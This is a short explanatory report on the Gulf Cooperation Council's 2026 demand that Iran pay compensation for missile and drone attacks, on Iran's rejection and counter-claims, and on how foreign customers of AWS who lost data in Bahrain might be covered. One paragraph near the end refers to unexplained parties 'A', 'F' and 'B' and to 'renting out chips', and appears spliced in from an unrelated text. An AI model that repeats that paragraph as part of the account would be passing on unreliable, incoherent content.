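The Gulf states are seeking compensation for Iran's attacks in 2026. In October the foreign ministers of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a regional bloc that includes the UAE and Bahrain, asked the UN Security Council to make Iran pay for all the damage, Shafirko reported in *Страны Персидского залива потребовали от Ирана компенсаций за удары* (2026). The bloc's secretary-general, Jasem Albudaiwi, repeated the demand before the Security Council on 13 November. He said more than 7,000 missiles and drones had been launched at Gulf states, according to Xinhua's *Iran rejects Gulf states' compensation demands* (2026).

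Both demands cite Resolution 61/1 of the UN Human Rights Council, whose resolutions do not bind states. The Security Council could impose a binding duty to pay, as it did on Iraq, but any of its five permanent members could veto this. Compensation could also come through a peace settlement. *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states* (Massoud, 2026) reports that Albudaiwi told the council any future agreement with Tehran must address Gulf security concerns.

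Iran rejected the demand two days later. According to Xinhua, Iran's foreign ministry argued that the country had acted in self-defence against American military targets, and that countries which let others use their territory to attack Iran could not claim reparations. In a letter to the UN, Iran has itself demanded full compensation from Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan for allegedly facilitating the American and Israeli attacks. AzerNEWS's *Iran demands compensation from Gulf states* notes that Iran has not provided independently verifiable evidence that the six states actively facilitated the attacks.

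A could make a similar accusation against F for hosting B's project, but renting out chips is very different from providing a base for air strikes, and A would again have to show what F knew.

Even a successful Gulf claim might not compensate everyone who lost data. The GCC represents its member states, but AWS is American and many of its affected customers had no real presence in the region. A foreign company whose only copy of its data was in Bahrain would depend on its own government to claim on its behalf, unless a settlement with Iran covered foreign companies, as the 1991 resolution on Iraq did.
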